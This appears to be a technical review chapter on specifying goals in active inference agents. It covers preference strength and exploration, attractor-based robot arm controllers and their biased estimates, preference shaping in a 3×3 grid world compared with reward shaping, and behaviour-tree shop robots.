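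The remaining assumption is that an observation, on average, improves the expected task reward by at least as much as it reduces the information still to be gained. Otherwise the agent may become "distracted" and collect information instead of doing its task. For instance, a robot might keep inspecting the markers around its dock instead of driving in. To prevent this, the designer has to make the preference strong enough, with either a large enough λ or large enough differences in reward.

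Sophisticated inference makes distraction more of a concern. Its planning already accounts for how future observations will help the robot earn reward. It then adds an information bonus, and Wei warns that the agent may gather more information than the task requires.

### Too strong and too weak

A preference can also be too strong. *Curiosity is Knowledge* (Li, Parashar and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that choose a series of experiments, with information gain multiplied by a curiosity coefficient that plays the role of 1/λ. The paper proves that enough curiosity leads the agent's beliefs toward the truth and limits its total loss, provided that the observations can distinguish the true explanation from the false ones. Curiosity is high enough when, for at least one available experiment, the weighted information gain is at least as large as the expected loss.

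Li and colleagues simulated agents searching for the source of a chemical plume and related unknowns. They found that the agents needed more curiosity when each sensor reading gave less information, but that too much curiosity made the agents' estimates worse. The right amount of curiosity therefore depends on the sensors as well as on how much the designer cares about the result.

Their limit on total loss also includes the difference between the cost function the designer wrote and the true cost, added up over every step. In a test on allocating power in an electricity grid, they added a constant error to the written goal, and the losses kept growing at a roughly steady rate. More curiosity doesn't remove this part of the loss, because curiosity helps the agent learn about the world and the mistake is in its goal.

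Nuijten and de Vries varied the strength of the preference, λ, on three simulated control tasks: the mountain car, balancing a pendulum, and balancing a pole on a cart. Their agent began with no data and learned its model as it acted, and they ran it six times on each task at each setting. With λ from 1 to 10, every run succeeded. With λ at 0.1, some agents kept exploring instead of holding the goal, and only four of six runs succeeded with the pendulum and two of six with the pole. All six mountain car runs still succeeded, but in this version the car could stay in the goal area without effort once it had passed the hilltop.

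Removing the information gain entirely, which corresponds to an infinite λ, made all six runs fail on both the pendulum and the mountain car. The reward was flat everywhere except near the goal, so it could not guide the agent until the agent got close. The cart-pole runs all succeeded, because even random movements often swing the pole upright. The setting that makes an agent with a perfect model maximise reward can therefore stop a learning agent from finding any reward.

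Sajid and colleagues say that active inference has no separate setting to balance exploration against reward, although they grant that precision plays a similar role. Nuijten and de Vries explicitly treat the scale of the preference as an exploration weight. One setting worked for all their tasks. This is a practical advantage over a reinforcement learning method they tested, because that method's best exploration bonus ranged from 0 to 10 depending on the task. But their tasks were small and used the same form of reward. Nuijten and de Vries expect the best setting to change on larger problems, because information gain grows with the number of variables in the model and the preference doesn't.

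### Preferences over states or readings

The strength of a preference also depends on whether the designer applies it to the robot's sensor readings or to its hidden states. Suppose a power sensor is correct only 60% of the time, and the designer writes a preference of 0.8 for charging and 0.2 for not charging. If the preference applies to the states, a plan that is certain to charge the robot has a risk 1.39 lower than one that is certain not to. If the same numbers apply to the readings, the sensor's errors reduce the difference to 0.28. With a precision of 1 in the choice between plans, the robot would choose to charge 80% of the time in the first case and 57% in the second.

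*Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, by Champion, Bowman and colleagues, compares four formulas that researchers use for expected free energy. The two that use preferred readings are the equivalent pair from the charger example. The other two, risk over states plus ambiguity and a version built from entropy and expected energy, also equal each other. When the preferred readings are those the preferred states would produce, the score based on states is never lower than the score based on readings. But the two scores can differ, so a designer can't switch from one to the other and assume that the goal has stayed the same.

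The formulas also differ in their theoretical support. The formula based on states follows from the assumption that the agent will make its future states match its preferences. Champion and colleagues found no equally rigorous justification for the formula based on readings, even though all the others can be recovered from it, either exactly or as an upper limit.

They also show that some preferences over readings don't correspond to any preference over states. With the 60% sensor, even a robot that is certainly charging sees "charging" only 60% of the time, so no mixture of states can satisfy a preference for seeing it 80% of the time. Solving for the state probabilities gives 2 for charging and −1 for not charging, which is impossible. A robot can still plan with such a preference and will choose the action that comes closest. The mismatch causes difficulty when a designer tries to translate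 the goal into states, or to use both kinds of preference in one system.

A perfect sensor removes the problem and makes the two kinds of risk equal, as in the docking example. With an imperfect sensor, Champion and colleagues consider preferences over states safer, because every such preference is valid. But they acknowledge that preferences over readings are often more practical, because the designer can write them before the model is complete.

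## Robot arms that reach because they expect to be at the target

The planning agents in the last section keep their preferences separate from their estimate of the present. An attractor prior combines the two. The robot's model includes the assumption that its arm is moving toward the target, and the robot uses the same model to estimate where its arm is. Between 2016 and 2020, three teams used this method to make robot arms reach, first in simulation and then on real machines.

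### How an expectation moves a joint

Take a single joint with a sensor that reports its angle, y. The robot stores an estimate of the angle, μ, and an estimate of the velocity, μ′. The designer chooses a target angle, μ\*, and writes down how the joint supposedly moves:

f(μ) = κ(μ\* − μ)

The gain κ sets how fast the robot expects to approach the target. With a gain of 1 and a target 1 radian away, it expects to move at 1 radian per second and to slow down as it gets closer. This expected motion doesn't describe the physics of a real arm, which has weight and friction and needs its motors to reach the target.

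The robot then computes two errors. The sensory prediction error, y − μ, is the gap between the reading and the estimate. The dynamics prediction error, μ′ − f(μ), is the gap between the estimated velocity and the assumed one. If all the distributions are bell curves, the free energy is a weighted sum of the squared errors, apart from a constant:

F = ½ [Π_y (y − μ)² + Π_g (μ′ − κ(μ\* − μ))²]

The sensory precision Π_y sets how heavily the robot weights its sensor readings, and the goal precision Π_g how heavily it weights the assumed motion. Working controllers usually add similar terms for velocity readings.

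The robot reduces F by changing its estimate and its motor command at the same time. The estimate follows this rule:

rate of change of μ = μ′ + k_μ [Π_y (y − μ) − κΠ_g (μ′ − κ(μ\* − μ))]

Inside the brackets, the first term pulls the estimate toward the reading and the second pulls it toward the target. The motor command, a, follows the mountain car's rule, with a constant, k_a, in place of the command's effect on the reading:

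rate of change of a = −k_a Π_y (y − μ)

The motor command depends only on the sensory error, because the motor can change the reading but not the assumption. Suppose the joint is at 0 and the target has pulled the estimate up to 0.2. The reading is now lower than the estimate, so the command increases and the joint turns toward 0.2. The target keeps pulling the estimate ahead until the reading, the estimate and the target all match.

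The designer sets six quantities by hand: the target, the gain, the two precisions, and the learning rates k_μ and k_a, which determine how quickly the estimate and the command change. Only the target specifies the goal, but the arm may fail to reach it if the other five are wrong.

### Three arms and three kinds of target

In *Active inference and robot control*, Pio-Lopez, Nizard and colleagues (2016) used a simulated PR2, a two-armed research robot on wheels. Its seven-jointed arm had to reach a target point in space. They wrote a complete control law into the robot's expectations instead of the simple formula above. The first rule was that each joint should turn so that the part of the arm beyond it pointed at the target. The second rule bent or straightened the arm at the shoulder and elbow, because the first could get stuck when the arm was fully stretched. The team chose six constants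 for these rules and gave the robot the exact relationship between its joint angles and its hand position.

The results are averages over 20 runs in each of four conditions. Without noise, the hand reached the target accurately. With noise in either the joint sensors or the vision, it took a worse path but still arrived, and with noise in both, it mostly failed to reach the target. The summed distance from the noise-free path was 0.14 with noisy vision, 0.28 with noisy joint sensors and 1.22 with both.

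The team lowered the precision of the joint sensors to let the arm move. Otherwise, the evidence that the arm was still would have outweighed the expectation that it was moving. The mountain car had the same problem when its expectations were too imprecise.

Pio-Lopez and colleagues argue that active inference needs no cost function because prior beliefs replace it. But they acknowledge that "all the heavy lifting is done by the generative model", and their model contained a working controller built around the arm's geometry. As with the mountain car, a reward (here, minus the distance between hand and target) would have been much shorter to write, but the robot would have had to discover how to move.

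The next system took its target from a camera. Oliver, Lanillos and Cheng (2019), in *Active inference body perception and action for humanoid robots*, used an iCub, a child-sized humanoid. According to Lanillos and colleagues, it was the first physical robot to use active inference both to perceive its body and to move it. The attractor was:

pull = gain × (position of the object − predicted position of the hand)

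The robot located the object with cameras in its eyes. A standard geometric calculation converted the pull toward it into velocities for three arm joints and one torso joint, so nobody had to specify joint angles. When a person moved the object, the target moved with it. A second attractor turned the head to keep the object centred in the left eye's image.

In one test, iCub's hand had to visit the eight corners of an imaginary box. The mean error was 0.67 cm with the active inference controller and 1.69 cm with iCub's usual software, which calculates the joint angles for each position. The difference reflects visual feedback more than how the goal was specified. The active inference controller used the cameras to correct the movement along the way, while the usual software made no visual corrections, so errors in its model of the body remained.

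The robot recognised its hand by a visual marker. When the researchers removed this marker, put a similar one on a tool and moved the tool sideways, the arm moved the opposite way to compensate. With the marker on the robot's forearm, the arm moved the marker towards the target but couldn't get it all the way there. The designers wanted the hand at the target, but the goal they specified depended on the marker being where the model expected the hand.

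Oliver and colleagues tuned the variances, action gains and velocity limits by experiment. They thought the biggest obstacle to using the method more generally was the engineering specific to iCub. When both arms could reach for the object, both did, because the goal gave neither arm priority.

Pezzato, Ferrari and Hernández Corbato used the simple formula with a gain of 1 in *A Novel Adaptive Controller for Robot Manipulators based on Active Inference*. Their robot arm, a Franka Emika Panda, has seven joints, so its goal was a list of seven angles in radians. To imitate moving an object between two bins, they sent it a new list every six seconds, such as [1, 0.5, 0, −2, 0, 2.5, 0]. The goal is short, but someone first had to work out which angles would put the gripper in the right place.

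Apart from the target, the controller had six adjustable numbers, shared by all seven joints. Four set the confidence in the sensors and in the assumed motion, and two were learning rates. A conventional adaptive controller the team used for comparison needed 17 numbers per joint, or 119 in total.

The team first set all the confidences to one and switched off the motors, then raised the learning rate for the estimate until it responded quickly enough. Next, they switched the motors on and raised the other learning rate until the arm reached its target with large oscillations. Finally, they damped the oscillations by reducing confidence in the noisiest sensors and in the velocity estimates. This is much less work than adjusting 119 numbers, but somebody still has to watch the arm and decide when it is moving well enough.

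The researchers tuned both controllers on a deliberately crude simulation that modeled the arm's parts as boxes with incorrect masses. On the real arm, the active inference controller worked immediately, with some jitter, while the conventional controller triggered a safety stop. After retuning, both could move a nearly empty water bottle and a full one, but the active inference controller moved more smoothly. It could tolerate the inaccurate simulation partly because it did not model the arm's weight or friction. It assumed only that a positive torque on a joint increases that joint's angle and velocity.

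### A joint that believes it has moved

Suppose something blocks a joint at an angle of 0 when its target is 1. The sensory precision is 4, the goal precision is 1, and the gain is 1. If the robot correctly estimates that its velocity is zero, the estimate of its position settles where the two pulls balance:

μ = (4 × 0 + 1 × 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.2

The sensor keeps correctly reading 0, but the robot estimates that the joint has moved a fifth of the way to the target. More readings don't correct the estimate, because the target keeps biasing it too.

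The gain also affects the error. With the same precisions, the estimate settles at κ²/(4 + κ²), which is 0.0025 for a gain of 0.1, 0.5 for a gain of 2, and 0.94 for a gain of 8. Baioumy, Mattamala and Hawes, in *Variational Inference for Predictive and Reactive Controllers*, tried these three gains in a simulation of a mass on a spring. With the highest gain, the estimate stayed close to the target while the mass was elsewhere. They describe choosing the gain as a compromise between estimation and control. A gain near zero gives an accurate estimate but no movement toward the target, and a very large one gives strong control but almost no estimation.

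Tuning can't remove this bias without also removing the movement. The motor command changes only when the reading differs from the estimate, so if the robot correctly estimated that a resting joint was at 0, the command would stay the same and the joint would not move toward 1.

*Unbiased Active Inference for Classical Control* (Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues, 2022) shows how a target can bias a robot's estimate of its position, using a simulated two-joint arm that ran into an obstacle. At one moment, the first joint's sensor read −0.355 radians, the target was −0.2, and the estimate was −0.304. With equal precisions and a velocity estimate of zero, the estimate would have been −0.278, halfway between the reading and the target. But the robot also estimated that the blocked joint was moving at 0.053 radians per second, which shifted its position estimate. Because the gap between the reading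 and the estimate never closed, the motor command kept growing, and the arm swung far past its target once the obstacle was gone.

The bias also affects anything else the robot computes from its estimate. For example, a robot can learn a sensor's variance from the squared difference between its readings and its estimates. For the joint stuck at 0, the robot would learn a variance of 0.2², or 0.04, even though the sensor makes no errors.

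This complicates attempts to reduce the number of settings the designer has to choose. In *Active Inference for Integrated State-Estimation, Control, and Learning*, Baioumy, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) let a Panda arm learn some of these settings, which damped oscillations and made the controller less sensitive to poor starting values. But the 2022 study points out that a precision learned this way reflects both the noise in the sensor and how aggressively the controller acts.

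### Taking the goal out of the estimate

Baioumy, Pezzato and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-tolerant Control of Robot Manipulators with Sensory Faults using Unbiased Active Inference*, proposed a repair after finding that a sudden change of target could look like a broken sensor. They added the motor command, u, to the robot's model:

p(x, u, y) = p(u | x) × p(y | x) × p(x)

Here, x is the joint's true position and velocity, and y is what the sensors report. The old controller put the target in p(x), whereas the new one uses an ordinary prediction, which is the last estimated position plus the distance the joint should have covered since then at its estimated velocity.

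The target is now specified in p(u | x), a bell curve over motor commands centred on the command that a chosen controller would give. The designer can use almost any controller, including one that multiplies the remaining distance, μ\* − μ, by a constant P.

For the joint stuck at 0, the reading, the prediction and the estimate are now all 0. The command settles at P × (1 − 0), so the motor keeps pushing toward the target even though the estimate correctly shows that the joint hasn't moved. The separation is exact only after the command has settled, because until then the difference between the actual command and the chosen controller's command can still affect the estimate.

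In 2022, Baioumy and colleagues compared the two versions over 100 simulated reaches, with and without temporary collisions:

| Controller | Final distance from target (radians) | Settling time (seconds) | Overshoot | Error in estimated position (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no collision | 0.00003 | 3.70 | 0.12% | 0.042 |
| Unbiased, no collision | 0.0058 | 5.15 | 8.44% | 0.0004 |
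| Standard, collision | 0.00006 | 5.04 | 43.90% | 0.170 |
| Unbiased, collision | 0.0053 | 5.86 | 11.65% | 0.0005 |

After a collision, the standard controller's estimate of the arm's position was off by about 10 degrees on average, compared with about 0.03 degrees for the unbiased controller. The unbiased controller also overshot much less, but it took longer to settle and stopped about a third of a degree from the target, while the standard controller stopped almost exactly on it. When nothing got in the way, the standard controller overshot less than the unbiased one. Its biased position estimate therefore caused problems mainly when the arm hit something.

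The same was true of a real Panda, which the team wanted to use around people and delicate goods in shops. When a person held the arm away from its target position and let go, it swung well past the target under the standard controller but returned without a large overshoot under the unbiased controller.

### What remains of the original idea

In its account of active inference, *From pixels to planning* (2024) restates the original idea that the agent predicts the sensory consequences of acting and reflexes then make the prediction come true. With the unbiased controller, the robot instead expects to send the command that would take it to the target, rather than to be there. It still minimises a single free energy to estimate its state and choose its command, but the goal is now part of a controller that the designer could have used without active inference.

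The new arrangement lets the designer express other preferences as expectations about commands. Expecting commands to follow a bell curve centred on zero discourages large ones, and centring the curve on the previous command makes the motion smoother. Baioumy and colleagues note that the zero-centred curve is equivalent to the squared penalty on effort in a standard control method. These expectations therefore reintroduce the kind of weighted terms found in a reward function, with variances in place of weights.

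Baioumy's doctoral thesis, *Decision-Making in Robotics as Probabilistic Inference*, includes both studies of the unbiased controller. Baioumy considers it trivial to say that inference can represent any decision problem, and instead asks of each problem, "is it useful to do so?" For the blocked arm, writing the model out as probabilities was useful because it showed that the target and the sensor were both influencing the same estimate, though it did not make the target easier to choose.

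The predictive controller by Baioumy, Mattamala and Hawes preserves more of the original idea. It applies the expectation of being at the target to the next moment instead of the present one, and uses a model of the machine's motion to find a command that would make the expectation true. When the target moved quickly back and forth, the average error fell from 0.45 m with the older method to 0.012 m. However, the designer has to supply a model of how the machine really moves, which the simple attractor did not need.

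Attractors remain in use. *Confidence-Aware Decision-Making and Control for Tool Selection* (2024) gives an arm target values for angle, velocity and acceleration, each with its own precision. *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks* (2025) extends attractors to the whole body of a mobile robot.

Other designers keep the goal completely separate from the estimate, as the planning agents do. Paterson, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm*, simulated arms with three to six links that had to touch two of four objects at the same time. The robot estimated its position from its joint sensors and a model of its motion. A separate preference scored possible movements:

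ln P = −(1/2σ²) Σ p_k (1 − φ_k)² + constant

For each object k, φ_k is 1 when the arm touches the object and falls toward 0 as the arm gets farther away. The weight p_k is the probability that object k is a target, and σ sets the strength of the preference. The robot tried random sequences of motor commands in its model, chose the one with the best average score, carried out its first command and planned again. The score gives partial credit for getting closer, much like the reward for the docking lawnmower.

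When the team told the robot which two objects to touch, setting every weight to 1 or 0, it succeeded in 564 of 576 attempts. In a second test, the robot had to infer the targets from a simulated user who reported being satisfied or dissatisfied with previews of its movements. It succeeded in 423 attempts, even though its model of how the user answered was exactly right. By the end of an attempt, the pair it considered most likely was correct only 17% to 47% of the time, depending on the number of links. The arm could still succeed when that pair was wrong, because its movements depended on the probabilities for all four objects and the task had no penalty for touching extra ones.

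## Four ways to write the same goal in a grid world

Most active inference experiments try only one preference distribution per task, so they can't show how much the results depend on how the designer wrote it. In December 2025, Torresan and colleagues published a comparison of four types of simulated agent that were given the same task and differed only in their preferences.

On a 3×3 grid without obstacles, the agent has four moves to get from the top-left tile to the bottom-right one. Each move can go in four directions, so there are 256 possible plans. The six that succeed combine two moves right and two moves down in any order. The agent always sees which tile it is on. A given move from a given tile always has the same effect, which the agent has to learn by trying it. The agent keeps no record of its actions and has to infer them from the tiles it has seen. Ten agents of each type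 practised for 200 episodes of five time steps, one for the starting position and one after each move.

### The four preferences and their results

The team compared hard preferences, which concentrated probability on one tile, with soft ones, which gave more probability to tiles closer to the target. They measured closeness by Manhattan distance, which counts the horizontal and vertical moves between two tiles.

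They tested each kind with and without goal shaping, which moved the preference at each step to the next tile along a route the designers had chosen. Without shaping, the preference stayed centred on the bottom-right corner.

These preferences take different amounts of work to write. For a hard, unshaped goal, the designer specifies only the final tile and how strongly the agent should prefer it. A soft goal also requires a measure of distance, and Manhattan distance works well here only because the grid has no walls. For a hard, shaped goal, the designer specifies a tile for every move, which in this grid amounts to writing out the solution.

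| Preference | Success over 200 episodes |
|---|---|
| Hard, with shaping | All ten agents succeed in every episode from the eighth onward |
| Soft, with shaping | Most learning is over by episode 17, but some agents fail in several later episodes |
| Soft, without shaping | Success rises, drops sharply near episode 50, then mostly stays at 60% or above |
| Hard, without shaping | The same pattern, with a smaller drop but slightly fewer successes overall |

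Without shaping, agents with soft preferences were on the goal tile 15% of the time and agents with hard preferences 14.2%. The shortest route uses all four moves, so even a perfect agent would be there for only one step in five. These figures therefore correspond to success in about 75% and 71% of episodes, a small difference for ten agents of each type.

However, the unshaped agents learned more about the grid. They discovered all six successful routes and built more accurate models of what each move does. Agents with shaped goals settled on one route and had little reason to try others. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the unshaped agents might therefore cope better if something blocked a path, but they didn't test this.

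### Why the agents got worse

Strangely, agents that had found the goal later started missing it. The same thing happened in an earlier study from the group, *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025), which used the same grid. All its agents reached the goal by about episode 38, but the success rate later fell below 50% in some episodes. Agents that knew their past actions and agents that had to infer them both had this problem. In both groups, some failing plans had a lower risk than successful ones, and the study left the explanation to future work.

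The December paper attributes this to how risk is calculated for unfamiliar plans. Risk is the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it prefers, and it is large when the agent confidently predicts the wrong tile. If the agent has rarely tried a plan, it spreads its prediction over many tiles, including the goal, so the divergence is smaller.

To illustrate how large this effect can be, suppose the preference at every step is 0.92 for the goal tile and 0.01 for each of the other eight (these numbers are made up). If the agent is certain that a step will end on a wrong tile, the risk of that step is −ln 0.01, or 4.61. If it is certain that the step will end on the goal, the risk is −ln 0.92, or 0.08. If it considers all nine tiles equally likely, the risk is 1.91.

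| Plan | Risk at each of the four steps | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Known route to the goal | 4.61, 4.61, 4.61, 0.08 | 13.9 |
| Known route that misses the goal | 4.61, 4.61, 4.61, 4.61 | 18.4 |
| Route with wholly uncertain outcomes | 1.91, 1.91, 1.91, 1.91 | 7.6 |

The best plan has a risk of 13.9 when the agent is sure of each step, because the agent is then certain it will spend three steps away from the goal. When the agent is still uncertain, the plan's risk is only 7.6, so learning the right route can make that route look worse. In the experiment, the risks of the unshaped agents' plans also rose over roughly the first 60 episodes.

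A reward maximiser that used the logarithms of the same preferences as rewards would choose correctly. It would average over the nine possible tiles and give the uncertain plan a penalty of 4.10 per step, or 16.4 in total, against 13.9 for the known route. Risk is lower than this average penalty by the entropy of the prediction, which is ln 9, or 2.20 per step. The docking robot in the discussion of distribution matching received the same kind of credit for outcomes that varied by chance, but nothing in the grid varies by chance, so here the agent receives the credit for its own ignorance.

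Wei proves a general result that fits this pattern. The score that active inference gives a step is a concave function of the agent's belief, so a mixture of two beliefs scores at least as well as the average of their separate scores. An ordinary reward gives no such bonus for uncertainty.

### What kept the agents from failing completely

Two other parts of the agent limited the damage. The agent computes a separate free energy for each plan, which is high when the agent can't predict where the plan leads, and adds it to the expected free energy before comparing plans. This penalized unfamiliar plans, but not always enough, so some failing plans still became more probable than successful ones.

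As in the standard scheme, the agent makes the move with the largest total probability across all its plans, rather than following its single most probable plan. Three of the six successful plans start by going right and the other three start by going down, so three plans that share a first move can together outweigh a single failing plan that ranks above each of them. Torresan and colleagues credit this rule for the agents' continued success in most episodes. When the agents failed, the totals for wrong moves had overtaken those for correct moves by only a small margin.

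Trying an unfamiliar plan removes its advantage, because the agent then learns where it leads. Torresan and colleagues therefore call the effect an "implicit epistemic drive", an incentive to explore in addition to the information gain already in the score. Some of the misleading plans became less probable from about episode 160 onward.

This kind of exploration is harmless in a simulated grid, but a household robot might try an unfamiliar movement next to a shelf of glasses because it couldn't predict the result. The name "risk" is misleading here, since a low value doesn't mean that a plan is safe.

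### Changing the preference to fix the ranking

Goal shaping corrects the ranking for the route the designer chose. If each step in the illustration has a preference of 0.92 for the next tile on that route, following it incurs a penalty of 0.08 per step, or 0.3 in total, while the uncertain plan's penalty is still 7.6. But some other successful routes don't benefit. If the designer chose to go right twice and then down twice, an agent that goes down first and then right also reaches the goal on time, but its plan still has a penalty of 13.9 because it shares only the last tile with the chosen route.

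Torresan and colleagues consider soft preferences an effective way to limit the problem when there is no shaping. The slightly better results with soft goals are weak evidence for this, and a simple calculation casts doubt on it. If a soft preference falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) with each tile of distance from the goal, the known route has a penalty of 9.3 and the uncertain one 2.5, so the ranking is still wrong. An extremely hard preference, with a probability of one in ten million for each wrong tile, reverses the ranking, with penalties of 48.4 for the known route and 48.5 for the uncertain one. The strength of the preference, λ, again determines which plan ranks first.

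Softness causes a different problem when combined with shaping. Every move has a definite result, so an agent that knows the grid predicts a single tile at each step, which can never match a preference spread over several tiles. Even standing on the goal has a risk of 0.82 under the simple soft preference. In the experiment, all plans of agents with soft, shaped goals ended up with risks between 2 and 4, with no clear gap between plans that worked and plans that didn't.

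Designers can avoid some of this work by changing how the agent plans. *On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) describes writing a separate target for each time step as more complicated than specifying only the final goal. Its agents received only the final goal, planned backward from it, and behaved sensibly in standard grid worlds.

In a more recent agent, Nuijten and de Vries separate uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to ignorance by splitting the entropy of the predicted next state into random noise and information about the agent's model. They assume the noise is the same everywhere, so only the information affects how the agent ranks plans. The agent still has an incentive to explore unfamiliar plans, but this incentive shrinks as the model improves. Its performance didn't decline over 100 episodes.

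### The parallel with reward shaping

Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying a preference distribution "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function in reinforcement learning." They compare soft goals to dense rewards, which give frequent feedback, and hard goals to sparse rewards, which come only when the agent succeeds. They compare goal shaping to reward shaping, in which a designer adds rewards to guide learning.

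The comparison between soft preferences and dense rewards is helpful but not exact. Elsewhere, the same paper connects dense rewards with goal shaping instead. Soft preferences and goal shaping both guide an agent before it reaches the goal, but soft preferences do this by valuing nearby tiles, while goal shaping changes the target.

Reinforcement learning has the same trade-off. Sparse rewards are "often natural to specify but difficult to learn from", as *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts it, but adding rewards to guide the agent can also go wrong. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a simulated bicycle from 1998 that earned extra reward for moving toward a goal. It rode in small circles, collecting the reward repeatedly without reaching the goal. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a soccer agent that is rewarded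 for touching the ball and might learn to keep touching it instead of trying to win.

Reinforcement learning has a well-known safeguard against such failures, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a potential, Φ(s), which estimates how promising it is, and adds this bonus for moving from s to s′:

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the discount factor γ is 1, the bonuses along a route cancel except for the potentials at its two ends, so the bicycle would earn no net bonus by returning to where it started. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that the best behaviour stays the same however bad the potential is, even if the potential changes over time. In tasks that end after a limited number of steps, the designer also has to set the potential to zero in the final states.

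Goal shaping has no such guarantee. In the illustration, all six successful routes score 13.9 (lower is better) without shaping. A potential-based bonus would leave them tied, but a hard, shaped preference lowers one to 0.3 and leaves another at 13.9. This is harmless if the designer has chosen a good route, but if a chair blocks that route, the preference still favours its tiles over an open path to the same goal.

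In *IncentRL*, Wu, Kang and Yin (2026) add preferences to an ordinary reward by subtracting a penalty proportional to the divergence between an action's outcomes and the preferred ones. They point out that this generally isn't potential-based shaping. In one worked example, one action gives a reward of 1 but its outcome differs from the preference, while another gives no reward but matches the preference exactly. The agent chooses the second once the weight on the penalty exceeds 0.72. The action that is best under the original reward is certain to remain best only if the weight is small enough compared with the gap in long-term reward between that action and the next best.

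Wu and colleagues also trained agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a larger grid. After two million training steps, the agents succeeded 98% of the time with a penalty weight of 0.01 and 90.5% without the penalty, averaged over three runs. The penalty depended only on the agent's distance from a target, so the test doesn't show that writing it as a divergence helped. Distance can also be a poor measure of progress, because an agent may have to move away from its goal to reach the door. A soft preference based on Manhattan distance would have the same weakness in a grid with walls.

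### Beyond nine tiles

The experiment is small enough for the agents to check every plan. On a 5×5 grid, the shortest route between opposite corners takes eight moves. There are 65,536 possible eight-move plans, and 70 of them reach the opposite corner. Torresan and colleagues acknowledge that specifying a whole path may be infeasible in more complex environments, where agents would have to find their own way.

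Results may also differ between grids. A separate study, Kouw's *Effects of dynamic goal prior specification on grid-world agent trajectories*, varied four qualities of the goal. "Laziness" and "vagueness" strongly affected the agent's behaviour, while "indifference" and "dynamicity" had little effect. If dynamicity means changing the goal over time, that result contrasts with the large benefit of goal shaping on the 3×3 grid.

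Torresan and colleagues defined their agent's preferences over states, which was easy because each state was a tile with a known position. Nuijten and de Vries defined preferences over observations because their agent learned its own internal states. Without intermediate goals, their agent learned to keep a simulated pendulum upright for 75% of the steps in its tenth episode, and to keep a pole upright on a cart for 89%. A hard-to-reach goal can therefore work without shaping in larger problems, at least when the agent has a good reason to explore.

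The grid agents could also see exactly where they were. A robot with unreliable sensors may be unsure which intermediate goal it has reached, and a preference that changes on a fixed schedule can switch to the next goal before the robot is ready. For longer tasks, some simulated household robots have used sequences of desired states and had to check that each stage was complete.

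## Shop and household robots given a sequence of desired states

A robot stocking shelves can't switch goals on a fixed schedule like the one the grid agents used, because its gripper may slip or someone may leave a box in the way. *Active Inference and Behavior Trees for Reactive Action Planning and Execution* describes a shop robot that gets its next goal only after achieving the current one. A team at Delft University of Technology, led by Corrado Pezzato, built the robot with support from the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize.

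### Planning states instead of actions

The robot's program is a behaviour tree, a diagram programmers commonly use to organise a robot's task. At regular intervals, a signal travels from the top of the tree down its branches to nodes that either check a condition, such as whether the robot has reached the shelf, or run an action, such as driving there. Each node returns success, failure or "still running". A sequence node runs its branches from left to right, starting each one only after the previous one succeeds. A fallback node runs its branches in order until one succeeds.

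In an ordinary behavior tree, the programmer has to foresee what might go wrong and write a fallback for it. The Delft team added a new kind of node, the prior node, which specifies a desired state but no action. For example, one node sets a preference for holding an object, and active inference then selects the action. The programmer still orders the desired states and chooses them so that the robot can normally reach each one from the last with a single action. The robot therefore compares only single actions, which avoids rapid growth in the number of possible plans.

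The states are symbolic, meaning each is a yes-or-no fact. The shop robot used five: it is at the right location, it is holding the object, the object is within reach, the object is in its intended place, and that place is free. The designer also has to supply software that works out these facts from sensor readings. For instance, the software can check whether an object is within reach by trying to compute a grasp.

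A prior node for holding the object sets the preference [1, 0]. These numbers are scores on a logarithmic scale, which a softmax turns into probabilities of 0.73 for holding the object and 0.27 for not holding it. In the robot's model, an attempt to pick up the object succeeds 90% of the time. The attempt therefore has a risk of 0.09, compared with 1.31 for doing nothing, so the robot tries to pick it up.

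### Temporary preferences

The designers listed what each action requires and what it achieves:

| Action | Requires | Achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Move to a location | Nothing | The robot is there and the object is within reach |
| Pick up the object | Object within reach, gripper empty | The robot is holding the object |
| Place the object | Intended place free | The object is in its place |
| Push | Gripper empty | The place is free |
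| Put the object on the robot's own plate | Nothing | The gripper is empty |

If the best-scoring action has an unmet requirement, the program adds the missing fact to the preferences with a score of 2, sets the action aside and chooses again. It repeats this until it finds an action the robot can carry out. If it runs out of actions, the prior node reports failure and the rest of the tree takes over. The program deletes each temporary preference once the robot has satisfied it.

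In one of the team's examples, the robot carries an object to a table and finds a box in the way. Placing the object requires a free spot, so the program adds a preference for one. Pushing the box aside would free the spot, but it requires an empty gripper, and the tree still specifies a preference for holding the object. That preference therefore becomes [1, 2], where 1 is the tree's score for holding the object and 2 is a temporary score for an empty gripper. Because the empty gripper scores higher, the robot puts the object on its plate, pushes the box aside, picks the object up again and places it on the table. If both scores had been 1, neither state would have been preferable, so the designers' choice of 2 lets temporary goals override the plan.

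This saved the programmer from writing a fallback for an occupied table. But a preference for a free spot doesn't specify what should happen to whatever is occupying it. The obstacle in the example was a movable box, whereas a real shop might have a stack of glass jars there. To protect the jars, the designer would have to restrict the push action, for example to obstacles that aren't fragile.

The designer can also build safeguards into the behaviour tree. A safety check at the left of a sequence, such as a test for low battery, takes precedence over everything to its right, including the actions that active inference selects.

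### What the shop trials showed

The team first simulated a wheeled base with a Panda arm, which had to move an object from a crate to a table while other events helped or hindered it. They then used the same behavior tree, changing only the object and locations, on a real TIAGo, a wheeled robot with one arm, which fetched a product and stocked a shelf in a mock shop. The trials showed that the method works on a real robot and that a plan can transfer from one machine to another. But the team reports no success rates, so we can't tell how reliable the robot is.

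The team also proves that the robot will reach its goal after something unexpected happens, provided that its actions can meet all the missing requirements and that the designers have listed the requirements and effects correctly.

The researchers compare tree sizes to show that their method saves effort. A conventional tree for the same task needs 27 nodes and theirs needs six, a reduction of 78% (the paper reports about 88%). This count excludes the list of actions, the transition probabilities and the software that recognises the five facts. The designer writes these only once for each robot, so the saving is greatest when the same robot has many tasks.

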